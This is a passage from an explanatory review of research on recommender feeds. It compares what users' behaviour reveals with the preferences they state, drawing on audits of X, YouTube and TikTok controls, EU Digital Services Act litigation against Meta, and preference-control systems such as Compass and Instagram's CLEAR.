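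The volunteers, who had to be willing to let researchers copy or alter their feeds, were also unusual. In the 2023 audit, 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Bluesky's users also lean left. If left-leaning people dislike the ranked feed mainly because it shows them right-wing posts, a sample with more Republicans might have objected less. Epstein and colleagues used quotas to balance the parties, but these don't account for how people who agree to install an extension may differ from those who don't.

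Results from one platform may not hold on another, because platforms differ in their users, their ranking weights and what they recommend from accounts users don't follow. In an earlier version of their paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking increased posts from the other political side more than posts from the user's own. They noted that a study of Facebook had found the opposite. An audit of Twitter therefore cannot establish what engagement-based ranking does in general, and it is even weaker evidence about non-political content on other platforms, such as cookery videos on TikTok.

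These findings describe earlier versions of the platform's recommender. Milli and colleagues collected their data in February 2023, and Epstein and colleagues collected theirs in autumn 2024. X has since replaced its ranking model with a transformer and repeatedly changed its weights. Repeating either audit on the current feed would show which gaps come from engagement-based ranking and which from particular settings, such as a heavy weight on replies.

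Both audits also treat the accounts a person follows as a record of that person's own choices, but this record is imperfect. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often. In the 2023 audit, the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones. Someone who followed Reuters to keep up with the news did not necessarily want it to fill the screen. If the chronological feed poorly reflected what people had chosen, it was easier to beat, and the ranked feed's narrow win across all posts is weaker evidence in its favour.

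The algorithm also influences which accounts people follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. When people used to the ranked feed switched it off, the accounts they followed hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following accounts the algorithm introduced to them even after they switch it off.

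About three quarters of the participants were using the ranked feed when they joined that experiment. For people like them, the chronological feed already contains accounts they found through X's recommendations, so an audit that compares the two feeds will tend to underestimate how much the algorithm has changed what they see. It will also count some of X's past suggestions as the user's own choices. Pressing "follow" is still an explicit and voluntary signal, but the record of whom people follow does not separate the accounts they looked for from those that X showed them first.

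## Whether user controls work and how many people use them

User controls are the buttons, settings and text boxes that people can use to try to change what a feed shows them. Defenders of inferring preferences from behaviour can point out that few people use these controls, but critics can answer that the controls do so little that ignoring them is sensible. Researchers have studied what the controls do much more thoroughly than why people don't use them.

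### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports on an experiment at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension designed to add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the site's own signals: a dislike, "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or the removal of the video from the person's watch history. In the control group, the button sent nothing, and the sixth group had no button.

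To identify unwanted recommendations, Mozilla's *Quantitative study* paired each rejected video with every video YouTube later recommended to the same person, which produced about 163 million pairs. Research assistants, 24 in all, compared the videos in about 44,000 pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. For example, one volunteer rejected a video about the scariest twist endings in horror films and later got one about scary opening scenes. The researchers then trained a model on the assistants' verdicts to judge the remaining pairs.

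| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among hand-checked pairs | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | about 22% | 43% |

The last column comes from Mozilla, and most of the middle column comes from Tubefilter (2022). The 22% follows from the other figures, since it is about what remains of 39% after preventing 43% of it. Tubefilter describes these rates as shares of participants, but Mozilla calculated them as shares of video pairs.

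The middle column greatly overstates how often bad recommendations occurred, because the assistants mostly judged pairs chosen to cover the full range of similarity. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the rate across all pairs in the control group at about 2.3%. At that rate, 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations would resemble a rejected video if the user gave no feedback. If the buttons reduced the rate by the same proportions, "not interested" would cut this to about 20, and "don't recommend channel" to 13.

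A volunteer would struggle to notice the difference between 23 and 20. YouTube showed the average volunteer about 25,000 recommendations during the study, so a rate of 13 per 1,000 would mean more than 300 videos like the rejected one. That helps explain why one participant concluded that "eventually it always comes back".

In a statement that 9to5Google quoted, YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. It added that Mozilla had not accounted for how YouTube's systems work.

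This is a reasonable objection to the test of "not interested". Somebody who rejects a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau may object to the presenter, the channel, the subject or just that clip, and one press does not show which. Mozilla conceded that a single press should not necessarily suppress a topic permanently. But volunteers who did want a topic gone had no better button, so YouTube's reply also confirms part of Mozilla's complaint.

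The reply is less convincing for "don't recommend channel", which is a clear instruction. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. Among people whose button sent this instruction, the figure was still about 0.1%. Some of them may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

### Pressing the button forty times

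Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found that clicking "not interested" could be very effective. In August 2022 they ran 140 scripted accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then used a single method 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. The researchers recorded the top ten home page recommendations before and after.

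Pressing "not interested" reduced the topic's share of the home page by 88% on average. Deleting videos from the watch history reduced it by 77%, and pressing "don't recommend channel" by 49%. The share rose by 32% for accounts that only refreshed the page, though that increase could easily be chance. The samples behind these averages were small, with only 50 recommendations per topic and method (ten for each of five accounts).

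YouTube's "not interested" button prevented 11% of bad recommendations in Mozilla's study and 88% in the scripted one. The number of presses is a better explanation for the gap than a change at YouTube, because Mozilla had finished collecting data only weeks before the scripted study. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected anything rejected about five videos each, on whatever subjects annoyed them, while the scripts could press the button up to 40 times about the same topic. The scripts were also consistent, whereas a volunteer could reject one horror video and watch another a few days later.

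Where the recommendations appeared also mattered. Mozilla found the buttons slightly less effective for suggestions beside videos than for those on the home page. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect beside videos. That was a hard test, because their scripts checked the suggestions beside a video on the unwanted topic, and YouTube says those suggestions depend mainly on the video playing.

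The channel button worked. Channels that the scripts had blocked with it supplied at most 2% of the scripts' later home-page recommendations. Most of the remaining recommendations on the topic came from other channels, so a user who wants to avoid a topic has to block channels one by one.

### What the same test shows on TikTok

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* describes similar experiments on TikTok's mobile app. The researchers gave an account an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then replayed its viewing record to TikTok's servers from new accounts. This produced several accounts with the same history, which the researchers could treat differently.

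In a first trial with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "not interested". The last figure was about the same as for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The researchers then ran 15 trials across the three topics. The "not interested" button worked significantly better than skipping in ten of them and about as well in the other five.

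In these trials, the accounts that used the button watched each unwanted video before rejecting it. A system that relied only on viewing would have shown them more videos on the topic, but they saw fewer, so TikTok gave the explicit signal more weight than the viewing just before it. But TikTok has put the button in the share menu, where many people would not look for it, though users can also reach it by pressing and holding on a video.

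On both platforms, people who repeatedly reject a topic can clear most of it from the main feed, but doing so only occasionally probably changes little. None of these experiments tested the written requests that Instagram and Facebook now accept. Results also go out of date quickly, so Mosnar and colleagues called for continuous audits.

### When later behaviour contradicts an instruction

The TikTok researchers also switched some accounts from rejecting the topic back to watching it after 200 videos. They counted a relapse if such an account then saw significantly more of the topic than a copy that was still rejecting it.

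| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button therefore had some lasting effect, but later viewing could override it. This seems harmless for cooking, since someone who starts watching recipes again has probably become interested in them again. But a person trying to stop gambling might watch a betting video in a weak moment, and it would be unfortunate if that led the feed to show more.

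Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes somebody who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. After the results prove reassuring, both of them move on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that deliberately correcting a profile should work differently from training it through behaviour. If a platform treats a correction as one more signal, the user cannot tell when the correction will stop working.

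If pressing a button to see less of a topic takes 10 points off the topic's score and each later viewing adds 1, the eleventh viewing outweighs the press, even though the user has not withdrawn it. A platform could instead keep the topic out of recommendations for a month, whatever the user watches.

A rule can also stay in force after the user stops wanting it, as it would for a voter who bans politics and then misses news about the local school. Trattner's proposals address much of this problem. Users could choose to see less of a topic, pause it for a set time or exclude it until further notice. A pause would last the full period unless the user deliberately ended it, but "show less" could still adapt to behaviour. Users could still find the topic through search or accounts they follow, and the platform would tell them what would replace it in their feed.

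Platforms could still misread a request, such as one to keep a local newspaper in the feed but remove the disaster videos. Trattner therefore wants platforms to show users how they have interpreted each request so that users can correct mistakes.

### What European law protects

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, protects some choices about feeds. As Trattner summarises it, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users choose and change their preferred option directly. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Neither article gives users a general right to reset a feed.

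The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending complete and permanent resets and feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects. Platforms do not have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission considers them when it assesses whether a platform is meeting its duties to protect children.

In a Dutch case, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how long a user's choice of feed lasts. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but put users back on the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between some of its sections. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October 2025 that this broke Articles 27 and 38 (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The court reasoned that somebody who moves to another part of an app has not decided to go back to profiling. It also said that making people choose repeatedly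 leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice of feed and make the option easy to find. The penalty was €100,000 per day of non-compliance, up to €5 million, according to an agency report on SpaceDaily. Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months, but introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users did not get them until at least mid-March, a delay Meta attributed to technical problems.

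In March an appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Bits of Freedom writes in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that it had used Meta's platforms more in recent months than ever before, to check whether the company was obeying the court.

The order protects a user's choice between kinds of feed. It does not require a platform to keep following requests made within a personalised feed, such as a request for less football, and later viewing can weaken the effect of those requests.

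### How many people use the controls

Platforms can count each use of their controls, but outsiders have little of this data. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into how often people use these controls, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling.

The survey that Liu and colleagues ran alongside their YouTube experiment gives some idea of how many people use the controls. They recruited 300 American adults who had used YouTube, kept the 274 who passed the attention checks, and weighted the answers by age and gender.

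| Button | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Rated effectiveness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Remove from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The second column of figures covers only people who knew about the button and had seen recommendations they did not want. If people who have seen unwanted recommendations are as likely as everyone else to know about "not interested", then about 46% of them have used it at least once (83% of 56%). This suggests the control is not neglected, though someone who pressed it once three years ago counts the same as someone who presses it daily.

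People rated the channel button as more effective than "not interested", but it was less effective in the tests with scripted accounts. People may have rated it higher partly because its effect is easier to see, since a particular channel disappears. YouTube also explains the button better. Superbloom's *Dark patterns in user controls*, a usability review, found that YouTube shows a clear message when somebody blocks a channel but leaves it unclear what "not interested" will do.

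In Mozilla's experiment, volunteers with only YouTube's own controls gave about 37 pieces of negative feedback for every 1,000 videos they watched, while those who also had Mozilla's button gave about 80. The difference was not statistically significant because a few people pressed far more than everyone else. Among volunteers with 50 or fewer presses, the rates were 23 and 50, a significant difference. YouTube's controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation and Mozilla's takes one, so a small reduction in effort roughly doubled the rate of feedback.

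Even so, about two thirds of the volunteers who had the button never pressed it, assuming the six groups were equal in size. Only 6,147 of nearly 19,000 rejected a video, although they had all joined a study of unwanted recommendations and were presumably more bothered by such recommendations than most people.

Fewer people use controls that take more work. Bluesky has about one custom feed for every 460 accounts, though subscribing to someone else's feed is easier and more common. Switching between X's two tabs is easier still, and about a quarter of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using the chronological feed when they joined.

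When LessWrong, a discussion forum, introduced a highly adjustable feed, one of its developers wrote that very few users change settings, even when they would like the result more (*LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*). One early user set the recommender's slider to zero but still saw recommendations hours later, because the setting had not saved.

### Prompting people while they scroll

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a browser extension of the same name that does most of this work for users of YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user writes a preference such as "scientific fun facts" and marks it "See More" or "Avoid", and a language model expands it into a list of the kinds of video it covers. Because YouTube loads videos in advance, Compass has time to describe each one from its title, tags and three still images, and to measure how well the video matches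 each preference.

When a match is uncertain, Compass immediately asks the user whether the video fits and revises the list based on the answer. If a user watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest a new "Avoid" preference. It also occasionally shows users a summary of what they have been watching.

Compass then steers the feed by turning what people say they want more of into fake viewing, because YouTube's recommender already learns from viewing. If fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, Compass searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. The recommender treats these as the user's own actions and adjusts. If it responds too slowly, Compass inserts a matching video directly into the feed. Compass also removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user reaches them.

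Barua and colleagues ran a 10-day study of Compass with 15 people, asking them to complete up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a simpler version with the same kind of preferences page but no prompts. The simpler version steered the feed once when someone added a "See More" preference, and after that only if they returned to the page and pressed a button.

| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
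|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

Compass users made 92 refinements, 73 of them in the feed itself. The seven people with the simpler version made one refinement in total, and one person forgot that the system existed. Both groups set up and deleted preferences about equally often, so they seem to have been equally interested in shaping their feeds at the start. Compass users felt significantly more in control than the other group, and their feeds were just as varied.

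The gap in refinements results partly from the study's design, since only one group kept getting questions. It shows that people will answer a short question while scrolling, but not that they became keener to manage their feeds. Barua and colleagues attribute the better match largely to the simulated viewing, which Compass started by itself. Software that steered the feed automatically without asking further questions might have achieved much of the gain.

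The 49.3% also counts videos that match preferences people had written down. It does not measure whether people enjoyed those videos more than the ones they would otherwise have seen. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions on "Avoid" preferences, where both filtered videos automatically.

With only 15 participants, the size of these effects is very uncertain. The measured gap in matching videos was 29 percentage points, but if the spreads that Barua and colleagues report are standard deviations, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 48. The gap also shrank from session to session, because the simpler version's feeds started much lower and improved faster. The participants came from a university population, and the researchers mainly sought people aged 18 to 24. Participants used a desktop computer, although most people watch short videos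 on a phone. Two and a half hours of use is too little to show whether people would tire of the questions. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than definitive.

### Why people leave the controls alone

People who don't use a control may be content with their feed or unaware that the control exists. Others may have tried it, seen no change and given up, which psychologists would call learned helplessness.

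Contentment cannot fully explain why people rarely use the controls. Users of the simpler version had asked for particular videos and got them only a fifth of the time, yet they averaged fewer than two presses of the button that would have helped. But they may have been content in a weaker sense. Skipping a bad video takes one swipe, and many people may reasonably prefer that to opening a menu. Low use would then show that bad videos are only a small annoyance, which doesn't mean the feed is showing people what they want.

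There is better evidence that people don't use controls because they don't know about them. In the YouTube survey, 44% of Americans did not know about the "not interested" button, and four in five of those who did had used it. That share might be lower among people who learned about the button from advertising, since some of those who already know about it found it only when they were looking for a way to get rid of a video.

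Learned futility also has some support. DataEthics.eu's *Investigation Shows That YouTube's User Controls are Ineffective* reports that about 39% of the 2,758 people in Mozilla's survey felt that YouTube's controls had not changed their recommendations. Engadget's *YouTube's 'dislike' barely works, according to new study on recommendations* reports that some participants had resorted to watching videos while logged out or through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. These participants were dissatisfied, but they had volunteered to describe their struggles with YouTube, so such people could be a much smaller share of all users. Compass users also pressed "like" and "dislike" significantly more than the comparison group. Barua and colleagues think this was because a press could now have a visible effect.

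A platform could distinguish between the explanations with a randomised trial. It could tell some users about a button, show others what each of their presses changed, and adjust a third group's feeds based on their answers to a few questions.

| If low use is due to | Telling people about the button | Showing what each press changed | Adjusting the feed for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | Use hardly changes | Use hardly changes | They like the feed no better |
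| Ignorance | Use rises and stays higher | Helps mainly those who already knew | They like the feed better |
| Learned futility | Use rises briefly, if at all | Use rises and stays higher | They like the feed better |

If people liked the adjusted feed better but still ignored buttons they knew about and trusted, effort would be the likeliest remaining reason.

The evidence so far suggests that people leave the controls unused partly because they don't know about them and partly because using them takes effort. It also suggests that people who have tried the controls and been disappointed see no point in using them again. None of this evidence justifies assuming that people who don't use the controls are satisfied with their feed.

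The Dutch ruling has created a further test. Since January 2026, Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands have been able to choose a feed without profiling and keep it without choosing again, a guarantee that users elsewhere in the EU have not had. If many more Dutch users now stay on that feed than before, and there has been no similar rise in Belgium, having to choose it repeatedly was putting people off. If the numbers have barely changed, most people either prefer the personalised feed or still don't know they can leave it, and a survey could show which. Meta could settle much of this by publishing the figures.

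## Whether stated preferences are a better guide

Much of the case for user controls assumes that when people's words and behaviour disagree, their words are closer to what they want. Behaviour can mislead, as it does with the guest who finishes a second bowl of chips. But what people say can also be wrong, so asking the guest beforehand might not have worked any better.

### Declared interests and the news people open

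Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, analysed the logs of a mobile news app from January to June 2026. Users of the app select the categories of news that interest them. For 698 users, Park compared these declared interests with the three categories in which each person had opened the most articles, or with fewer if they had opened articles in only one or two.

For 77% of users, the category they read most was among their declared interests. Yet the two lists had an average overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1. Park measured overlap with the Jaccard index:

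overlap = categories on both lists ÷ categories on at least one list

Suppose Maya says she is interested in politics, science and sport, but mostly opens articles about sport, crime and celebrities. Only sport is on both lists, and the two lists cover five categories in total, so her overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. If she reads sport most, she also counts towards the 77%.

Both figures are less impressive when compared with chance. When Park shuffled the declared lists among users, 62% of people still had their most-read category on the list they received, and the average overlap was 0.16. One category attracted 69% of all clicks, which helps explain why other people's lists matched so often. Declared interests are therefore only a weak guide to what a particular person reads.

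Long lists also lower the overlap score. If Maya had declared ten categories, including all three that she reads most, her overlap would still be only 0.3. Short reading histories lower the score too. Among people who had opened at least ten articles, the average was 0.31.

More seriously, this audit tests declared interests against clicks, when whether clicks show what people want is itself in dispute. Maya may have forgotten to declare an interest in crime, or she may open crime stories that she would rather skip. The log records only that she opened them, not whether she read them.

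Clicks also depend on what the app shows people. About 65% came from headline sections. Users can adjust the weight their profile gives each category. Among clicks from headlines, the category people opened most carried an average of 12% of the weight in their profiles, compared with 20% among clicks from category pages. People who went looking for a kind of news seem to have stayed closer to their declared interests than people who clicked on a headline. Park had only the latest version of each profile, though, and some users may have changed their declared interests to match their reading.

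### Judging forecasts by later ratings

A fairer test would judge both stated preferences and behaviour by what people think of something after trying it. The MovieLens study, *You Know What You Will Like*, did this with 551 forecasts from 277 members. Their expectations of unseen films had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for models the researchers trained.

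The researchers think of a rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = the film's general appeal + the member's generosity + the match between member and film + chance

With millions of ratings, a recommender can estimate well how appealing a film is in general and how generously a member rates. It can estimate how well the film suits that member only as far as their past ratings reveal it, whereas the member may remember that the trailer was dull or that a trusted friend loved the film. Members' expectations reflected more than which films are generally good. After the researchers subtracted an estimate of general appeal and generosity, those expectations correlated at 0.63 with what remained, compared with 0.47 for the best model.

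Stating an expectation might have influenced the later rating. To check, the researchers used 238 films that members said they had not seen but had in fact rated, typically about four years earlier. The expectations could not have influenced these old ratings, though some members may have half remembered the film. Members' expectations correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, and the recommenders did at least as well, at 0.69 to 0.73. The recommenders had far more data here because the films were older and had more ratings, and the members were heavier users.

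Two further results limit what a feed could gain by asking users. Members' advantage over the trained models was smaller at ranking items, which a feed has to do. When a member later rated two films differently, the member's expectations had ranked them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the models, a gap that could be due to chance. Members' earlier expectations about other films, even similar ones, also could not replace their expectation of the film in question. This may help explain why declared interests in the news app were a weak guide, since a profile covers whole categories rather than single items, as the film forecasts did. A platform that wanted such forecasts would have to keep asking for them, and MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the prompts.

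### Curating for an invented person

Film ratings mostly measure enjoyment, but people may want accurate news whether or not they enjoy it. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24.

Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. Half the posts came from sources the researchers classed as low quality, such as unreliable news outlets, conspiracy pages and highly partisan pages. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not engage with such posts significantly more.

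However, Kim and colleagues had screened out four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did. People counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news after giving such news no more than one coin. The contrast between coins and engagement therefore partly results from how the researchers chose the sample, and the study cannot show how common such gaps are. The exclusion suited their purpose, which was to learn how people who have a gap make sense of it.

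In a later interview, each participant chose one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. The participant built an ideal feed for that person from 15 posts, explaining each decision to rank or discard a post. The researchers then showed the participant the same posts ranked by how much engagement they had received on Facebook.

The feeds people built had more trustworthy sources near the top, and they resembled the engagement-ordered feed less than random selections did. Their balance of left-leaning and right-leaning sources was about as even as in the engagement-ordered feed, and one participant deliberately put Fox News next to CNN. Most participants were more satisfied with the feed they had built, but they were comparing their own work with a list that nobody had personalised, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that they would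 enjoy using such a feed.

Kim and colleagues asked participants about invented people to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. Participants could speak freely because they did not have to admit their own tastes. But this also changed the question from what they wanted to see to what somebody else ought to see. A participant could easily recommend fact-checks for an imaginary 18-year-old but never read one. The researchers acknowledge that participants might reason differently about their own feeds.

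Four participants ended up with something close to engagement-based ranking. Two did this deliberately, reasoning like a company that wants to hold people's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable. Their stated preference may have been sincere, but they needed help to act on it. This is a reason to let people choose the criterion and have a system judge which posts meet it.

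### Stated and reflective preferences

People often state preferences hastily, whereas their reflective preferences are the ones they hold after thinking about their goals. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* sets an even higher standard, namely what users would want to do with more information and more time to deliberate. Nobody can observe that directly. What people say and what they do are both evidence of it, and the quality of that evidence depends on the circumstances.

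Social desirability probably distorts answers most on subjects people are proud or ashamed of. Few people would lie about how much they expect to enjoy a thriller, but many would like to be someone who reads about foreign policy, and may overstate their interest in it. People may also misstate their preferences to get better recommendations, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns. Behaviour can be misleading for a similar reason. *PILOT* (2025) cites research in which people avoided posts they would otherwise have engaged with because they feared it would change their feed. A guilty pleasure may therefore be missing from both a person's stated interests and their viewing history.

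People's goals also change. Someone who asks for marathon training advice in March and injures a knee in June may start skipping the running videos long before they remember to withdraw the request. Behaviour is the better guide in such cases because it reflects the change without any effort from the user.

But the feed may have caused the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that systems trained to maximise long-term results have an incentive to manipulate what users want, and that even systems trained only for immediate results can shift preferences in undesirable ways. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. If a year of combative political clips gives somebody a taste for them, that person's clicks and stated preferences may agree by December,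 but this would not show that the feed had served them well. A record of what they said they wanted in January would reveal the change, though somebody would still have to decide whether to follow the earlier preferences or the later ones.

People can often judge an unfamiliar thing once they see it. In the MovieLens study, members' expectations had a correlation of 0.74 with their later ratings even for the third of films whose genres they knew least, compared with 0.57 for one of the trained models. Inference still seems useful for interests people have not yet discovered, since they cannot request something they have never come across and many tastes are hard to put into words. A system could therefore find unfamiliar items and ask the user which ones appeal. The MovieLens result covers only films that people went on to rate, so it leaves out films they dismissed and would have loved.

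### Does satisfying preferences justify a recommender?

Even perfect knowledge of somebody's preferences might not be enough to justify what a recommender does. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, criticise the usual justification, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers commonly say that recommenders estimate users' preferences and use them to recommend good items.
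2. This implies a justification: recommenders make people better off, because people are better off when they get what they prefer.
3. The justification needs a coherent account of how choices relate to preferences, and of which preferences matter for welfare.
4. Research on recommenders has no such account. It relies on outdated economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted.

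Khosrowi and Beck conclude that the justification is flawed and question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. A recommender could still benefit people, but predicting their preferences accurately would not prove that it does.

The argument also applies to stated preferences. A person who asks for day-trading tips has clearly stated a preference, but satisfying it may cost them their savings. Those who would rely on stated preferences need to explain which statements matter for welfare, just as those who would infer preferences from behaviour need to explain which clicks do.

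The best reply is that recommenders can be justified without a complete theory of welfare, just as a librarian can help people find good books without one. Preferences need only be decent evidence of what is good for somebody, and people usually know more about their own lives than a company does. Recommenders can also be justified without appealing to welfare at all, because adults are entitled to decide what they read, even if they sometimes decide badly. That entitlement favours explicit requests over inferences from behaviour, because a request is a decision about the feed, whereas lingering on a video often isn't.

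That reply does not cover everything a feed does, however.

 

The platform still has to rank thousands of items the user has given no instructions about, and it needs some reason for weighting a reply ten times as heavily as a like. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (2025) proposes to keep the predictions but use them to maximise an explicit measure of social welfare, as welfare economists do. Somebody would have to choose that measure, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* points out that every method of combining people's preferences involves value judgements. Feeds that satisfy individual users may also be bad for public debate. When researchers re-ranked Twitter feeds by readers' stated preferences, the feeds became less angry and hostile but showed people fewer posts from their political opponents, which could reinforce echo chambers.

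### Letting statements set the bounds

Stated preferences and behaviour can both mislead, so a feed could use them for different purposes. Users could exclude some topics and guarantee space for others, and the feed could use predictions from their behaviour to choose items within those limits. Users would then only have to state the few preferences they are sure of.

A limit set by the user is stronger than a weight in the ranking formula because it applies regardless of predicted engagement. If a user excludes betting videos, the system removes every one it detects.

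*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Meta built for Instagram's Your Algorithm. A language model infers interests from a person's recent activity, and the system keeps only those supported by at least three past actions. It stores the user's additions and deletions separately, and these override the inferences until the user changes them.

When somebody adds an interest, the system searches for matching videos, temporarily raises their ranking and can reserve a few of the top places for them. It uses any relevant viewing history to find videos on the topic that suit the person's tastes. It also tracks how much of each interest the person has recently seen, so it can hold back a topic that appears too often or look for more videos on one that starts to appear less.

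When 393 users checked 7,261 of the interests that the system had inferred and displayed, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% were things they had watched without being personally interested, and 29% were passing interests. A short list that users can correct therefore catches some of the cases where what they watch differs from what they want.

The system also acts on requests. On average, people received a matching video the same day for about 80% of the new interests they declared. In a randomised experiment, switching off all the special treatment of declared interests reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points, so many of those interests would have received a match anyway. The search for extra candidates accounted for 13.7 of those points, more than any other component. Deletions worked less completely. Deleted interests were 11.8% less likely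 to reappear the same day when the system demoted similar videos than under the existing filter, which had evidently let some through.

Users had mixed reactions to the videos they had asked for. They liked 11.55% of videos that matched a declared interest, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, and used the content controls more favourably on the matching videos. But they skipped more of the matching videos within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each.

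Defenders of inference could say that people had asked for videos they did not much want to watch, while supporters of stated preferences could say that people approved of the videos but spent less time watching them. The comparison cannot show which is right, because Guo and colleagues did not randomise which videos matched a declared interest. The system may have chosen some matching videos more for their topic than for their appeal, and people who have just requested a topic may press "like" to get more videos about it. The randomised results show that Meta can deliver what people ask for, but not that this makes them better off.

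*CTRL-Rec* (2025) added written requests to an engagement-based film recommender with ordinary filters and tested it with users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Satisfaction averaged 5.7 with the requests and 4.9 with the filters alone, and participants did not report significantly more effort. The small trial of Compass, the YouTube extension, did not measure enjoyment.

Users' stated preferences have more influence when they guide the search for items to recommend, as on Instagram, than when they only reorder items that engagement ranking has already chosen, as in the experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues.

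Bounds work only if the system can recognise what they cover. On Threads, human reviewers checked 89 matches accepted by the relevance filter of *Dear Algo* (2026) and judged 94% exact. On Instagram, a separate AI model judged that 87% of sampled videos fitted the declared interest they were meant to match. Neither figure shows how many suitable items the systems missed.

Setting limits on topics also doesn't control which items the feed shows within them. Somebody who bans betting and asks for cooking may get the cooking clips that are hardest to stop watching, and stay just as long past when they wanted to leave. To prevent that, they would need to set a different limit, such as one on time, or the platform would have to choose cooking clips by something other than predicted engagement.
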